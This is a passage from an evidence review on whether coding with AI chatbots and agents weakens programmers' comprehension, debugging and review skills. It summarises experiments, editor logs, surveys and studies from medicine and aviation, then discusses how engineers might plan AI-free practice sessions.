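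That reversal should be interpreted cautiously. Almost everyone who used the agent did well on the original game, but only good programmers did well with the chatbot. Holding success equal therefore compares typical agent users with some of the strongest chatbot users. The researchers also adjusted for scores on the earlier web programming test, but its 12 multiple-choice questions can't cover everything that makes someone a good programmer. The agent group also had only a five-minute warm-up with the chatbot, which the other group had been using for most of an hour.

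The simplest interpretation is that students who used an agent ended up with better code but knew it less well, and that these effects roughly cancelled out when they spent 20 minutes making small changes. Good starting code helps someone extending a program, but it rarely helps a reviewer, whose job is to find out whether the code is good.

### What background skill contributed

Balepur and colleagues used the test of web programming to see what students' existing skill was worth. For each outcome, they fitted an equation of this form:

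score = b₀ + b₁ × chatbot + b₂ × background + b₃ ×

Here "background" is the result on the earlier test, and "chatbot" is 1 for students with the chatbot and 0 for students with the agent. The terms with "chatbot" are zero for the agent group, so b₂ measures how much background skill mattered when an agent wrote the code. For the chatbot group, the measure is b₂ + b₃.

Background skill predicted success on the original game in the chatbot group, but with the agent, weaker and stronger students did equally well. Background skill still predicted comprehension in both groups. In two related models of the agent group alone, students who scored 10 points higher on the earlier test scored about 5 or 6 points higher on the comprehension questions than students who prompted or reviewed in similar ways.

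This gives some support to the idea that programming skill still matters when reviewing code written by another person or an AI. It also means that a team can't tell from a good pull request whether the engineer who submitted it understands the code.

The result does not show that practice without AI would raise comprehension. Students with more background skill may also learn faster or read more carefully. The test covered HTML, CSS and JavaScript, the languages of the task, so knowing those languages may have helped more than general programming skill. When students had to extend their games, background skill predicted success in the chatbot group but not in the agent group, so it did not reliably make up for having skipped writing the code.

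### Hunting for planted faults

Neither experiment asked anyone to find a bug in someone else's change. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) came closer to testing this. Its 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers who knew at least basic Java. Each wrote one short piece of code by hand, produced another with a chat assistant, and only read the description of a third. The researchers rotated the three tasks across participants so that each task appeared in all three conditions.

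The researchers then planted defects in the code, such as a plus sign changed to a minus or a count that was off by one. Without warning, participants had to find four defects in each program they had produced and five in a program they had never seen.

| | Written by hand | Produced with AI | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
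| Marks on code that was fine | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, participants needed about 22% less time per defect in code they had written themselves than in code they had produced with AI. That difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). The difference between code produced with AI and unseen code was much larger, so people seem to learn a good deal about code by prompting for it and fitting it into a program.

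Much of the advantage in finding defects in one's own code came from memory. Participants said they had found 59% of the defects in their own code because they remembered what it had looked like, compared with 34% in the code produced with AI. Reviewers can't use memory in this way if they have never read the agent's original version of a change. The assistant saved about ten minutes of programming and added only half a minute to the search for defects. But participants missed a larger share of the defects in the code produced with AI, and each program was a single method, so the drawbacks might be greater in a larger system.

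The column for unseen code is the most relevant to review, since the person who has to approve an agent's change may be reading the code for the first time. In the experiment, participants who had not seen the code before missed a third of the defects, and about one in eight of their marks was a false alarm. Writing other code by hand would not have made this code familiar to them, so it could help only by improving their general skill.

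Each extra point of self-rated coding skill, on a five-point scale, went with about 37% less time per defect, while each extra year of professional experience went with about 5% more. As in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, years of experience seem to be a poor guide to who is good at this work.

Spinellis worried that reviewers may not notice when they don't understand a change. In these studies, people had a fair idea of how well they understood their code. Those who rated their understanding higher later found defects faster, and the students with the agent rated theirs lower than the chatbot group did. But 18 of 33 people in the fault-finding study gave the same rating to both programs they had produced, although on average participants did worse on the one produced with AI.

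Participants who kept more of the assistant's lines took longer to find each defect, as did those who copied more of the task description into their prompts. This was an unplanned analysis of a small sample, but Balepur and colleagues found a similar pattern. Students who copied the task's criteria into their prompts averaged 65% on comprehension, compared with 74% for those who turned the criteria into technical instructions.

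*Knowledge Markers* (2026) cites an experiment in which 18 of 26 novice students without AI fixed a timing bug, compared with 6 of 26 who had used AI freely until the researchers turned it off. The experiment was designed mainly to test an explanation gate, a tool that blocks AI-written code until the user has explained it correctly.

*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise for 917 students in an introductory C course at the University of Auckland. The students wrote prompts for code, and a system replaced correct AI answers with versions that contained a small bug. Students who got a planted bug were more likely to edit the code by hand, and to succeed on their next attempt, than students whose own prompt had led to the failure.

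Students described the work as useful practice in reading and reviewing code. But the course had warned them to expect mistakes, and failing tests showed them something was wrong. A reviewer gets neither clue when an agent delivers a change that passes its tests. Pădurean and colleagues also had no group that practised without AI, so the study does not show whether practice with or without AI works better.

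### Studies that found no loss

Several studies have looked for a loss of ability and found none. In a 2023 experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, novices learning Python with an AI code generator finished more tasks and scored higher on them than those without one. *Knowledge Markers* notes that they did no worse on later tasks without AI, and *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) reports that their retention did not differ significantly either immediately or a week later.

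*Knowledge Markers* also cites a 2026 study by Bassner and colleagues that compared people working without AI, with a general-purpose model, and with an AI tutor that gives advice without revealing the solution. Both AI groups did better on the exercise and were less frustrated, but they did not learn more or understand the code better.

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar web application, first without GitHub Copilot and then with it. The students worked faster and passed more tests with Copilot, but their comprehension scores did not change detectably (p = 0.59). They had already spent half an hour in the same codebase before using Copilot, which should have raised their second score and may have hidden a loss in comprehension. With 15 people, the study could also have missed a small or moderate effect.

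Students' comprehension was more closely linked to how they worked than to whether they used the tool. Those with higher comprehension looked back 4.7 times more often at code they had just written than those with lower comprehension. *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025), an earlier study of the same kind of task, reports that students who accepted Copilot's code in small pieces tended to succeed more often than those who accepted whole suggestions.

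Oertel and colleagues cite a study of 21 people by Alakmeh and colleagues that also found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI. However, the participants whom the AI had largely guided did well only while they had it.

These null results conflict with the Trio trial less than they first seem to. Small samples explain some of them. AI can also help novices reach material they would never have reached alone, which may offset what they lose by writing less. In a small experiment, *ChatGPT* (2026), all three unaided participants with a middling understanding of an unfamiliar program failed to change it correctly, while two AI users with a similar understanding succeeded. The AI made up for what they did not know about the code, which helps someone make a change but is a risk when the same person has to vouch for it.

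AI improved the finished work in almost all of these studies, but understanding did not improve as much in any of them. A meta-analysis that Bergh and Vassar cite similarly found that AI in programming education led to faster work and better task scores but no significant advantage in learning.

### After the first hour

The tests in the Trio trial and the web-game study came straight after the task, so the gap might have closed once everyone had forgotten the details. Bergh and Vassar checked this over two days. Their 55 undergraduates, nearly all with less than a year of C, wrote three short C programs using either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the programs and the search group 69%. On ten questions about the work, the ChatGPT group scored lower, 41% against 53%.

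Forty-eight hours later, the ChatGPT group scored 39% and the search group 52%. The groups had forgotten similar amounts, so the difference arose while they were working and persisted. By then, 12 of the 29 students in the ChatGPT group could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with one of the 26 in the search group. The search group had also spent longer on the programs (24 minutes against 16), which may account for some of the difference. In everyday work, people who use AI usually spend less time on the code too, because saving time is the main reason to use it.

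The evidence from a whole course is less clear. *Practical Implementation Report on Introducing Spec-Driven Development Using AI Agents* (2026) describes students building software in teams. Those who wrote code without AI had high comprehension throughout, while the heaviest AI users had very little in the middle of the project. Comprehension improved towards the end at every level of AI use, in some teams while they still used AI heavily and in others as they cut back. The students decided how much AI to use, so the stronger ones may have needed it less.

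A further reason for caution is that the experiments mostly used chat assistants or early agents running GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or similar models, which are far behind current agents. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents require even less from the user. Oertel and colleagues suggest that people might engage less with a stronger model's code because it needs less correction, but that the code might also be closer to what they expect and so easier to understand. No one seems to have repeated any of these experiments with a current agent.

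Yao followed programmers for much longer, using the records of 10,419 people on Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The records don't include AI use, so Yao inferred it from a pattern: more problems solved on the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick retries after an error. People whose practice fit this pattern more closely after ChatGPT's release gained slightly less in their contest ratings. A difference of one standard deviation in fit went with about 18 fewer rating points, or 6% of the average gain.

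The link was smaller, and could have been chance, among people who had also taken part in elite contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. Among newer entrants to one of these contests, a stronger shift towards the AI-like pattern was even associated with higher team scores. Yao suggests that people who get through AI-free qualifying rounds tend to use AI to support their practice, while others use it to replace practice. But programmers also solve more problems on the first attempt as they improve, with or without AI, so the result for the elite group may partly reflect ordinary improvement.

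Yao also cites an experiment in which practising patent lawyers drafted with or without AI for three months. On a later task without AI, the senior lawyers who had used it did better than the control group. The junior lawyers who had used it did about the same as the control group on average, but more of them did either well or badly. The researchers took this as a sign that AI had sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

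## Whether experienced engineers are losing skill

The senior lawyers already knew how to draft, and three months of using AI did not make them worse at it. Nobody seems to have run a similar test on experienced programmers, comparing those who work with agents for a year or more with those who keep writing code by hand. The Trio trial by Shen and Tamkin tested learning, and Vella and Blincoe asked engineers how their work had changed, not what they could still do unaided. Such a test may be getting harder to run, since METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports that more developers now decline to join its experiments because they don't want to work without AI.

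The evidence on programmers comes from logs of their activity and surveys of their beliefs. Researchers have measured performance only in other professions.

### What the logs show

Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, analysed logs from code editors made by JetBrains, where several of them work. The logs run from October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, to October 2024, before agents were common. They compared 400 devices whose owners used JetBrains' AI assistant every month from April to October 2024 with 400 whose owners never used it. The table shows the average change per month in the monthly count of each action.

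| Logged action | AI users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | +587 | +75 |
| Deletions | +102 | +7.6 |
| Starts of the debugger | no clear trend | −0.46 |

A debugger pauses a running program so the programmer can step through it line by line and see each variable's value. By the end of the two years, the non-users were starting their debuggers about 11 fewer times a month, while the AI users started theirs about as often as before. The AI users also typed more code each month. These logs show no lack of practice among the AI users that could lead to skill decay.

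The editor logs are limited evidence of whether engineers are losing skill. Sergeyuk and colleagues counted debugger starts as a rough sign of code quality, on the theory that people debug more when their code has more faults, but an engineer who is getting worse at finding bugs might also start the debugger more often. The two groups differed in more than AI use. The people who adopted the assistant were already more active in the editor, and some "non-users" may have been pasting code from ChatGPT in a browser. Most importantly, engineers using the assistants of 2024 still typed code themselves. An engineer who hands whole tasks to an agent types far less, so logs from 2026 might look very different.

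### What engineers report

A newer survey fills part of that gap. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026) asked 48 people between June and September 2026 how far 26 statements applied to them when they programmed with AI and without it. Thirty-three were software engineers, and the rest were students, researchers or educators. The table gives average agreement with some of the statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

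| Activity or experience | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stepping through code with a debugger | 3.92 | 2.69 |
| Finding and fixing bugs | 4.15 | 4.04 |
| Breaking a large problem into parts before coding | 4.23 | 3.67 |
| Having control over design and architecture | 4.54 | 3.38 |
| Losing track of what some code is supposed to do | 2.85 | 3.73 |
| Writing large blocks of original code from scratch | 3.44 | 3.52 |

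Engineers seem to fix as many bugs as before while doing less of the tracing by hand. Mali and colleagues treated the two ratings for finding and fixing bugs as practically the same because they were so close. If the AI finds the cause and the engineer approves the fix, the engineer could accurately report fixing bugs while getting almost no practice at diagnosing them.

The last row suggests that something like this is happening. People report writing as much original code from scratch with AI as without it, which is odd unless some of them count code that the AI wrote at their request. They may also be counting the AI's bug fixes as their own.

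The drop in debugger use is weaker evidence of lost skill than it seems, because programmers used debuggers less than researchers expected even before AI. Many prefer to print values or read the code. The survey also took place only once, so people had to remember or imagine how they work without AI. Those with at least five years of experience reported much larger differences than those with less, which could mean that they have given up more, or only that they have more to compare with.

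Engineers often say that they are losing skill. Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh, 93% of whom used AI several times a day. From a list of problems with people and teamwork that AI-generated code had caused, 64.2% chose skill degradation or reduced problem-solving. The same percentage said that AI had significantly helped them learn new concepts or technologies. An engineer could experience both, for example by picking up a new framework while getting slower at debugging. Jahan and colleagues say that the answers "do not establish measurable changes in developer ability".

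The wording of the list probably raised the first figure. When the survey asked people to describe in their own words a case where AI had caused trouble in a project, only 16 of 109 mentioned overreliance. But that question was about the project, so people had less reason to mention their own skills. One interviewee said, "my level of human thinking has dropped a lot." *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) reports that developers on Reddit and Hacker News describe a collective loss of skill in similar terms. These accounts show that the worry is common, and presumably some of these people are right.

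### Doctors who worked with and without AI

The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to mark suspicious growths on the screen, with the system on for some days and off for others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years of experience.

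A comparison like this can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed over the same months. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation, wider trends and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which lowers the detection rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients in each period had come in. A group of doctors who never got the AI would have helped to rule out these explanations, but the study didn't include one.

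*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises other published objections. The researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be chance (p = 0.071), and the number of advanced adenomas did not change. These results are hard to reconcile with a serious loss of skill, although a mild loss might show up first in the small growths that are easiest to miss.

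A later trial in Norway found no loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% after it was removed. The uncertainty range is about 23% to 31%, so the trial could have missed a modest loss. It also had no comparison group. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI. After it was removed, their detection rate, adjusted for differences between patients, returned to about its starting level.

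Even if the Polish result is real, it may not be skill decay. Doctors with decades of practice are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like, especially as they were still examining some patients without AI. They may have looked less carefully instead. The researchers suggest that using AI can leave doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they have to decide without it (quoted in Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*).

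The Polish study is more relevant to reviewing code than to writing it, because the doctors still held the camera and watched the screen while the AI pointed things out, much as an engineer reads a diff that an AI reviewer has already marked. An agent that writes the code takes over far more of the engineer's job.

### Losing the habit and losing the ability

Experiments with other tasks show that performance can drop quickly without any forgetting. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), researchers randomly gave some of 1,222 people AI help with mathematics or reading comprehension, then took it away. After 10 to 15 minutes with the AI, those people did worse than people who had never had it, and gave up more often. That is too little time to forget arithmetic, so they had probably got used to quick answers and become less willing to struggle.

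Not every study finds a loss of skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues that found none after AI help. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that when Italian users lost access to ChatGPT, the quantity and quality of their output did not change significantly overall, and less experienced users improved. But the study covered only a short period, and none of the users could have relied on ChatGPT for long, because Italy blocked it within months of its release.

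An engineer who struggles in a first AI-free session may have lost patience rather than ability, and repeating the session would help to tell which. Someone who has only lost the habit of working unaided should be back to normal after a few attempts, while someone who has lost a skill has to relearn it, though probably faster than the first time.

### After years of automation

Unlike the doctors and the people in those experiments, the accountants studied by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, had let a machine do their work for years. Lenharo reports that they had used automated software, without AI, continuously for more than a decade. When they lost it, they turned out to have forgotten how to do several routine tasks. They are probably the closest match to an engineer who leaves all the code writing to agents, but 40 of the 48 people in the survey by Mali and colleagues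 had been programming with AI for only one or two years.

Farrag (2026) notes in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* that current warnings about AI and lost skill build on studies of airline pilots, who have long worked with automation. In one of those studies, Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found that how well pilots flew by hand was related to how much they had flown recently.

The other is *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, by Casner and colleagues (2014). The researchers put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still read the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with flying by hand, such as keeping track of their position without the map display, deciding which navigation step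 came next, and noticing that an instrument had failed. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

Casner and colleagues tested the pilots only once, so they can't tell how good each pilot had been before. But the finding about wandering minds somewhat supports the idea that careful reviewing is itself a good way to practice.

### Which skills probably fade first

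*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur and colleagues, 1998), the standard meta-analysis of how people lose skills they don't use, combined 189 results from 53 articles. After more than a year without practice, performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations on average. People lost more on mental tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks that demand accuracy than on those that demand speed. They lost less when tested on recognition than on recall.

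Many of the people in this research had learned a task only for the study, so an engineer with 15 years of practice should lose much less skill. The order in which skills fade may carry over to such an engineer better than the amount lost. What follows applies these findings to programming, where nobody has tested them.

Syntax recall, the ability to write a language's notation from memory, should fade quickly because it takes both memory and accuracy, and engineers who use agents rarely need it. This fits Malouf's coding test, in which he could explain the solution but not write it. The loss matters little for a reviewer, who only has to recognize the syntax on the screen. But reviewers still need to know what the syntax does. One who has forgotten how Python treats default lists would see nothing wrong with `hidden=[]` in the invoice function.

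Engineers' ability to reason through a bug is more of a concern. Suppose a customer's payment bounces, the invoice fails to reappear in the list, and it comes back after someone restarts the program. A practiced engineer reasons that a restart does not change the stored data, so the fault must be in something the running program holds in memory. The engineer then looks for what persists between calls to the function and finds the `hidden` list. Each step depends on keeping an accurate picture of the program in mind, much like tracking an aircraft's position without a map. An agent can do all of this in a minute, so the engineer may stop doing it. Reviewing gives little practice, because a change that passes its tests arrives without a symptom to explain.

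Design judgement probably lasts longest, because it has no fixed sequence of steps to forget and reviewers use it whenever they ask whether a change is built sensibly. An engineer uses it, for example, to decide that the access check belongs inside `load_invoices`, so that the check runs on every call. But the people Mali and colleagues surveyed reported much less control over design when they worked with AI. An engineer who makes fewer design decisions, and rarely has to maintain the results, learns less about which ones were mistakes, so their judgement might go out of date without feeling weaker.

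### Signs an engineer can check

Engineers may not notice if they are losing skill. Farrag repeats a warning that AI assistants may weaken mental skills in ways their users cannot detect. In the earlier experiments, people had a fair idea of how well they understood a particular program, but a slow decline is harder to notice because they would have to remember accurately how good they used to be.

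Working with AI also makes a loss of skill harder to notice. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of asking an AI, then alone again. The researchers used each person's speed in the second round to predict their speed in the third. The prediction was too high by 0.22 correct answers a minute, on an average of 3.42, for people who had asked the AI for help, and too low by 0.15 for those who had not. Anyone who judges their ability by how well they work with an assistant is likely to overestimate it in the same way. Experienced developers misjudged even their own speed in METR's 2025 trial, believing that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

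A second problem is that participants in the puzzle study chose whether to ask the AI, and those who did may have been less able from the start. An engineer who compares themselves with a colleague who uses less AI could likewise mistake an existing difference in ability for skill loss, so their own earlier results are a better comparison. The table lists things to record and the other explanations to rule out. Nobody seems to have validated any of these records as a measure of skill decay.

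| What to record, with the AI off | What a decline could mean | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a written prediction of a short function's output turns out right | Weaker tracing of code | Harder functions, an unfamiliar language |
| Whether the first guess at the cause of a failing test is right | Weaker debugging method | A program the engineer doesn't know well |
| Minutes spent on a problem before wanting to ask the agent | Less persistence | Knowing that the agent would be quicker |
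| How often a basic construct needs looking up | Fading syntax recall | A recent change of language |

The first two are probably the most useful, because they have right answers and are close to what reviewers do. Engineers need to write down their predictions before running the program, since afterwards almost everyone feels they would have got it right. A single bad result means little. Comparing ten results from this month with ten from six months later, on problems of similar difficulty, would be more informative, but engineers who haven't started keeping a record can't make that comparison yet.

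Skill loss is even harder for managers to detect, because they mostly see finished work, and good pull requests are weak evidence of what an engineer can still do without AI. Bugs that a reviewer misses are better evidence, but their number also depends on how good the agents are and how large the changes have become. A manager might learn more during an outage of the AI service, or by asking an engineer to explain the cause of a recent failure and how they would have found it without AI. Even then, an engineer who struggles may only be new to that part of the program.

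## Planning AI-free sessions

Developers who deliberately go without AI mostly plan it by feel. In published accounts, they share a fear of losing skill or understanding, but differ on how long and how often to go without AI, for what work, and how strictly. None of these developers measured how well they reviewed code before or after.

### What developers do

The simplest arrangement is a fixed day. In *No AI Mondays*, Adamakis (2025) describes starting each week with only his editor and what he can work out alone. Using AI for unit tests did not worry him, because he knew them well and it only saved him time. But when he began testing with Storybook, a tool for building and checking interface components, he could not tell why a test had failed. AI fixed the errors, and he learned nothing. On Mondays he now stays with a problem until he has worked through it. He sometimes finds this uncomfortable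 and reports no other result.

The website No AI Fridays proposes, partly as a joke, that whole teams work without AI one day a week. It discourages doing any less.

Others prefer short sessions. In *Vibe Coding Is Making Us Worse Developers*, Harsh describes spending 45 minutes on a job interview problem that should have taken ten. Harsh now codes without AI for an hour a day and credits that hour with a recovery, but still lets AI write everything on some afternoons.

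In *AI Coding Tools Are Making Us Dependent*, 우병수 describes being unable to write a routine text-matching pattern on a train with no signal, after six months of daily Copilot use. 우병수 now does about a fifth of the work in a separate editor profile with suggestions off, and takes one real task per sprint (a team's short planning cycle) with no AI all day. 우병수 also writes a function from scratch each week, holds a debugging session each month, and spends a full day on a new feature each quarter. 우병수 logs each session in one line. The entries include taking 40 minutes to find a memory leak alone and feeling uneasy about a database design around the third hour of a full day.

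Turkovic set out a four-week programme in October 2025. In the first week, engineers turn AI off for three days, do small tasks and note each time they reach for it. They spend the second week rebuilding a module by hand and the third designing, writing and testing a feature. In the fourth week, they bring AI back for less critical work and rewrite one piece of old AI-generated code. Turkovic lists better debugging and sharper recall among the benefits, but he does not say how many people he asked or how anyone checked these benefits.

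Some people stop using AI for a month. Ahmad describes doing this in *I Stopped Using AI Tools for 30 Days*. He stopped because he could not explain his own pull requests when colleagues asked about them. In the first week, everything took longer, and he went back to reading documentation.

The longest break is the three months that Miguel Conner set aside at the Recurse Center, a programming retreat in Brooklyn. He chose the no-AI rule himself; the Recurse Center lists learning to code with agents among the things people might do there. Conner, who had built AI agents for a living for two years, wrote *I'm Coding by Hand* halfway through the retreat. By then, he and another participant had written the parts of a small language model without coding help from AI, though he had asked Claude about two or three bugs after trying to fix each for about 20 minutes. He found pair programming with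 people who had used Python for ten or more years by far the most helpful. When unsure of some syntax, one of them would type a tiny example into a terminal and have the answer in under a minute.

Conner also says that after weekly exercises in using the terminal, he has a good sense of which commands Claude Code is trying to run on his computer. The exercises covered exactly what he later had to judge when supervising the agent, so it may help to choose practice tasks that cover what an engineer will have to review.

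*Coding Without AI Will Become a Hobby* (2026) predicts that people will code unaided as a hobby rather than as a job, much as some grind their own coffee beans because they enjoy it, even though a machine is faster. This may well be right about writing code. But the essay also says that people who write every character know how the program works and can fix it when it breaks, and a working reviewer might code unaided for the same reasons. If the prediction comes true, hobbyists will get some practice anyway, though on small projects they picked for fun.

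### Which ability to train

Under Harsh's post, reader Valentin Monteiro objected that the bad interview proved the loss of only one skill, solving puzzles under pressure with no tools, which might not matter in production work. Harsh largely conceded. The same objection applies to any session planned around "coding" in general, so it helps to start planning from what a reviewer has to do.

Harsh writes loops and basic array operations by hand to avoid forgetting them. These are probably the least useful things for a reviewer to practise, since a reviewer only has to recognise a loop. Adamakis follows a better rule and lets AI do the repetitive work he already understands, but stops to figure out whatever he doesn't.

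Diagnosing bugs deserves more of the time, because reviewing gives little practice at it and the gap in the Trio trial was widest on debugging questions. Code understanding, which review agents often lack, comes next, at least for the parts of the system where the engineer approves changes. An engineer who reviews changes in a language they never learned properly needs to learn the language, and an hour a week spent maintaining existing skills will not be enough.

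Alertness belongs on the list too, but it needs a different remedy, which the flight-simulator experiments below suggest.

### Which task

**Predicting behaviour before running the code** is the cheapest exercise and the easiest to mark. The engineer takes a short function, writes down what it will return for a given input, and then runs it. This one computes how many seconds a program should wait before each new attempt to reach a server:

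```python
def retry_delays(attempts, base=2, cap=30):
    delays = []
    for n in range(attempts):
        delays.append(min(cap, base ** n))
    return delays
```

`retry_delays(6)` returns 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 30, because `range` starts at 0 and 2 to the power 0 is 1. Someone who skims the code may answer 2, 4, 8, 16, 30, 30. Whether a first wait of one second is a bug depends on what the team wanted, but a reviewer who gave the second answer could not have raised the question. The exercise trains tracing and very little else, so it will not teach anyone to notice a missing access check.

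Looking for a seeded defect, a flaw deliberately placed in the code, is closer to review. In the function above, changing `min` to `max` would make the program wait at least 30 seconds every time. Swaps like that are easy to make but also fairly easy to find. The project's own history is a better source of defects. Someone can undo an old bug fix and present the result as a new change, so that the engineer looks for a mistake somebody on the project really made. The batch should also include correct changes, because an engineer who knows that every change is faulty will keep looking until they find something, which is not how people review real work.

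An agent can prepare the batch the day before on a branch that nobody will merge, along with a hidden test that fails on each faulty version. Using AI to prepare the exercise does no harm as long as the engineer doesn't use it during the exercise.

Reviewing a real change before seeing the AI's review adds the least work, because somebody has to review the change anyway. 우병수 reads the diff, forms an opinion and writes at least one comment before asking AI what else there is. That order may help reviewers avoid narrowing their attention, as Tufano and colleagues found people did when they started from GPT-4's review. *Don't Outsource the Learning* (Osmani, 2026) cites a CHI 2026 study in which people who had access to a language model at the start of a task made worse decisions, even when they did the rest themselves.

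Military research gives another reason to expect this to get worse as review agents improve. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which people chose battlefield targets with an imperfect computer aid. Wrong recommendations made their decisions much less accurate, and the harm was greater when the aid was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time, presumably because people had less reason to doubt it. The aid's errors did not have this effect when it only listed the options with facts about each. An AI reviewer that delivers a verdict is more like the aid that made recommendations.

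After this exercise, the engineer can also compare their findings with the AI's, though the comparison won't reveal bugs that both missed.

Building a small feature by hand takes the longest of the four tasks, and it is the only one that requires the engineer to make design decisions. Conner noticed that when he wrote code by hand, he produced what he wanted and also learned the codebase, but with an agent he mostly got only the first. Osmani suggests a shorter version, in which the engineer recreates a piece of model-written code from scratch to check how much skill they have lost. The engineer needs to work from a description of the code, because copying it out by hand probably teaches little.

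### Whose code

Puzzles are convenient because they come with answers, no colleague has to prepare them, and mistakes don't break anything. 우병수 does three or four a month from sites such as Advent of Code to keep up the ability to hold a complicated problem in mind, choosing ones that are slightly too hard to be comfortable. One took 90 minutes. But puzzles don't teach a codebase's history, its other authors, or its unwritten rules about who must call which function, all of which a reviewer needs to know.

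Practising on the team's own code teaches those things, and it seems the better choice for someone with two hours a week. Oertel and colleagues found that people had an advantage when searching code they had produced themselves. That advantage came partly from memory, so it should apply mainly to the modules an engineer has worked on. An engineer who approves changes to the billing service, for example, would do well to practise there.

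Recently merged agent-written code from the team's codebase makes good practice material, because the engineer will be reading it for the rest of the week. Old bugs are better when someone else fixed them, since otherwise the exercise tests memory of the fix. Turkovic also recommends hand-writing integration tests, which check whether several parts of a program work together. This is a sensible way to practice understanding code, because the engineer must find out what each part requires from the others, and a slow or clumsy test does little damage. He advises against practicing on complex features under delivery pressure.

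Once a month, 우병수 investigates a real production problem alone before using AI. Making customers wait for the sake of practice would be hard to justify. A closed bug gives nearly the same exercise if the repository is set back to the day before the fix.

### How long, and how often

Two well-established findings from the psychology of learning help with planning these sessions. The spacing effect is that people remember more when they spread practice over several days than when they do the same amount in one sitting, and the longer they need to remember, the longer the gaps should be. Retrieval practice, which means trying to recall something and then checking the answer, usually strengthens memory more than rereading.

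Research on spacing and retrieval practice favours two short sessions on separate days over one long one, and exercises in which the engineer commits to an answer before seeing it. It also suggests retrying missed exercises after a week and again after a longer gap. Reading agents' diffs all week is closer to rereading than to recalling an answer. Most of the experiments behind these findings tested words, facts or passages of text, and diagnosing a fault in a payment system is a much more complicated skill to retain. The findings are therefore a reason to prefer sessions on Tuesday and Friday to a single weekly block, but they don't show how many minutes are enough.

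The developers' accounts are limited evidence on how long sessions should be. Ahmad's whole first week was slow, so a three-day break like the one that opens Turkovic's programme may end before the engineer has got used to working without AI, and any difficulty could reflect lost habit rather than lost ability. Conner's 20 minutes is a reasonable time to struggle with a bug before getting help. Design needs much longer, judging by 우병수's full-day session, in which trouble began only around the third hour. Forty-five minutes should be plenty for tracing and enough for a modest bug, but too little for a feature.

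Safety-critical industries have the same problem and have not agreed on how much practice is enough. *Agents That Teach* (2026) mentions proposals for minimum unaided practice in aviation and medicine. A review by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, reports that the reactor company NuScale planned to have operators periodically do some normally automated tasks by hand to prevent skill loss. The plan dates from 2016 and includes no results.

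### Ten minutes of manual control

The best-known experiments on adaptive task allocation, in which people briefly take a task back from a machine, concern lapses in monitoring, which develop faster than skill loss. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, used a simulated cockpit. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while software watched the engines. The software sometimes missed a malfunction, which the participants were supposed to catch.

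Participants worked through three 30-minute sessions. In one group, everyone took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, then handed it back to the software. In another, people took over only if they had been missing too many malfunctions. In a third, the software monitored the engines throughout.

*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, a US Navy report edited by Morrison (1993), gives figures for what appears to be the same experiment, with 18 participants who were not pilots. In the first 40 minutes, all three groups caught about 35% of the malfunctions that the software missed. After the ten minutes of manual work, the two groups that could take over caught about 62%, significantly more than the third group. Taking over on a fixed schedule worked about as well as taking over in response to poor performance.

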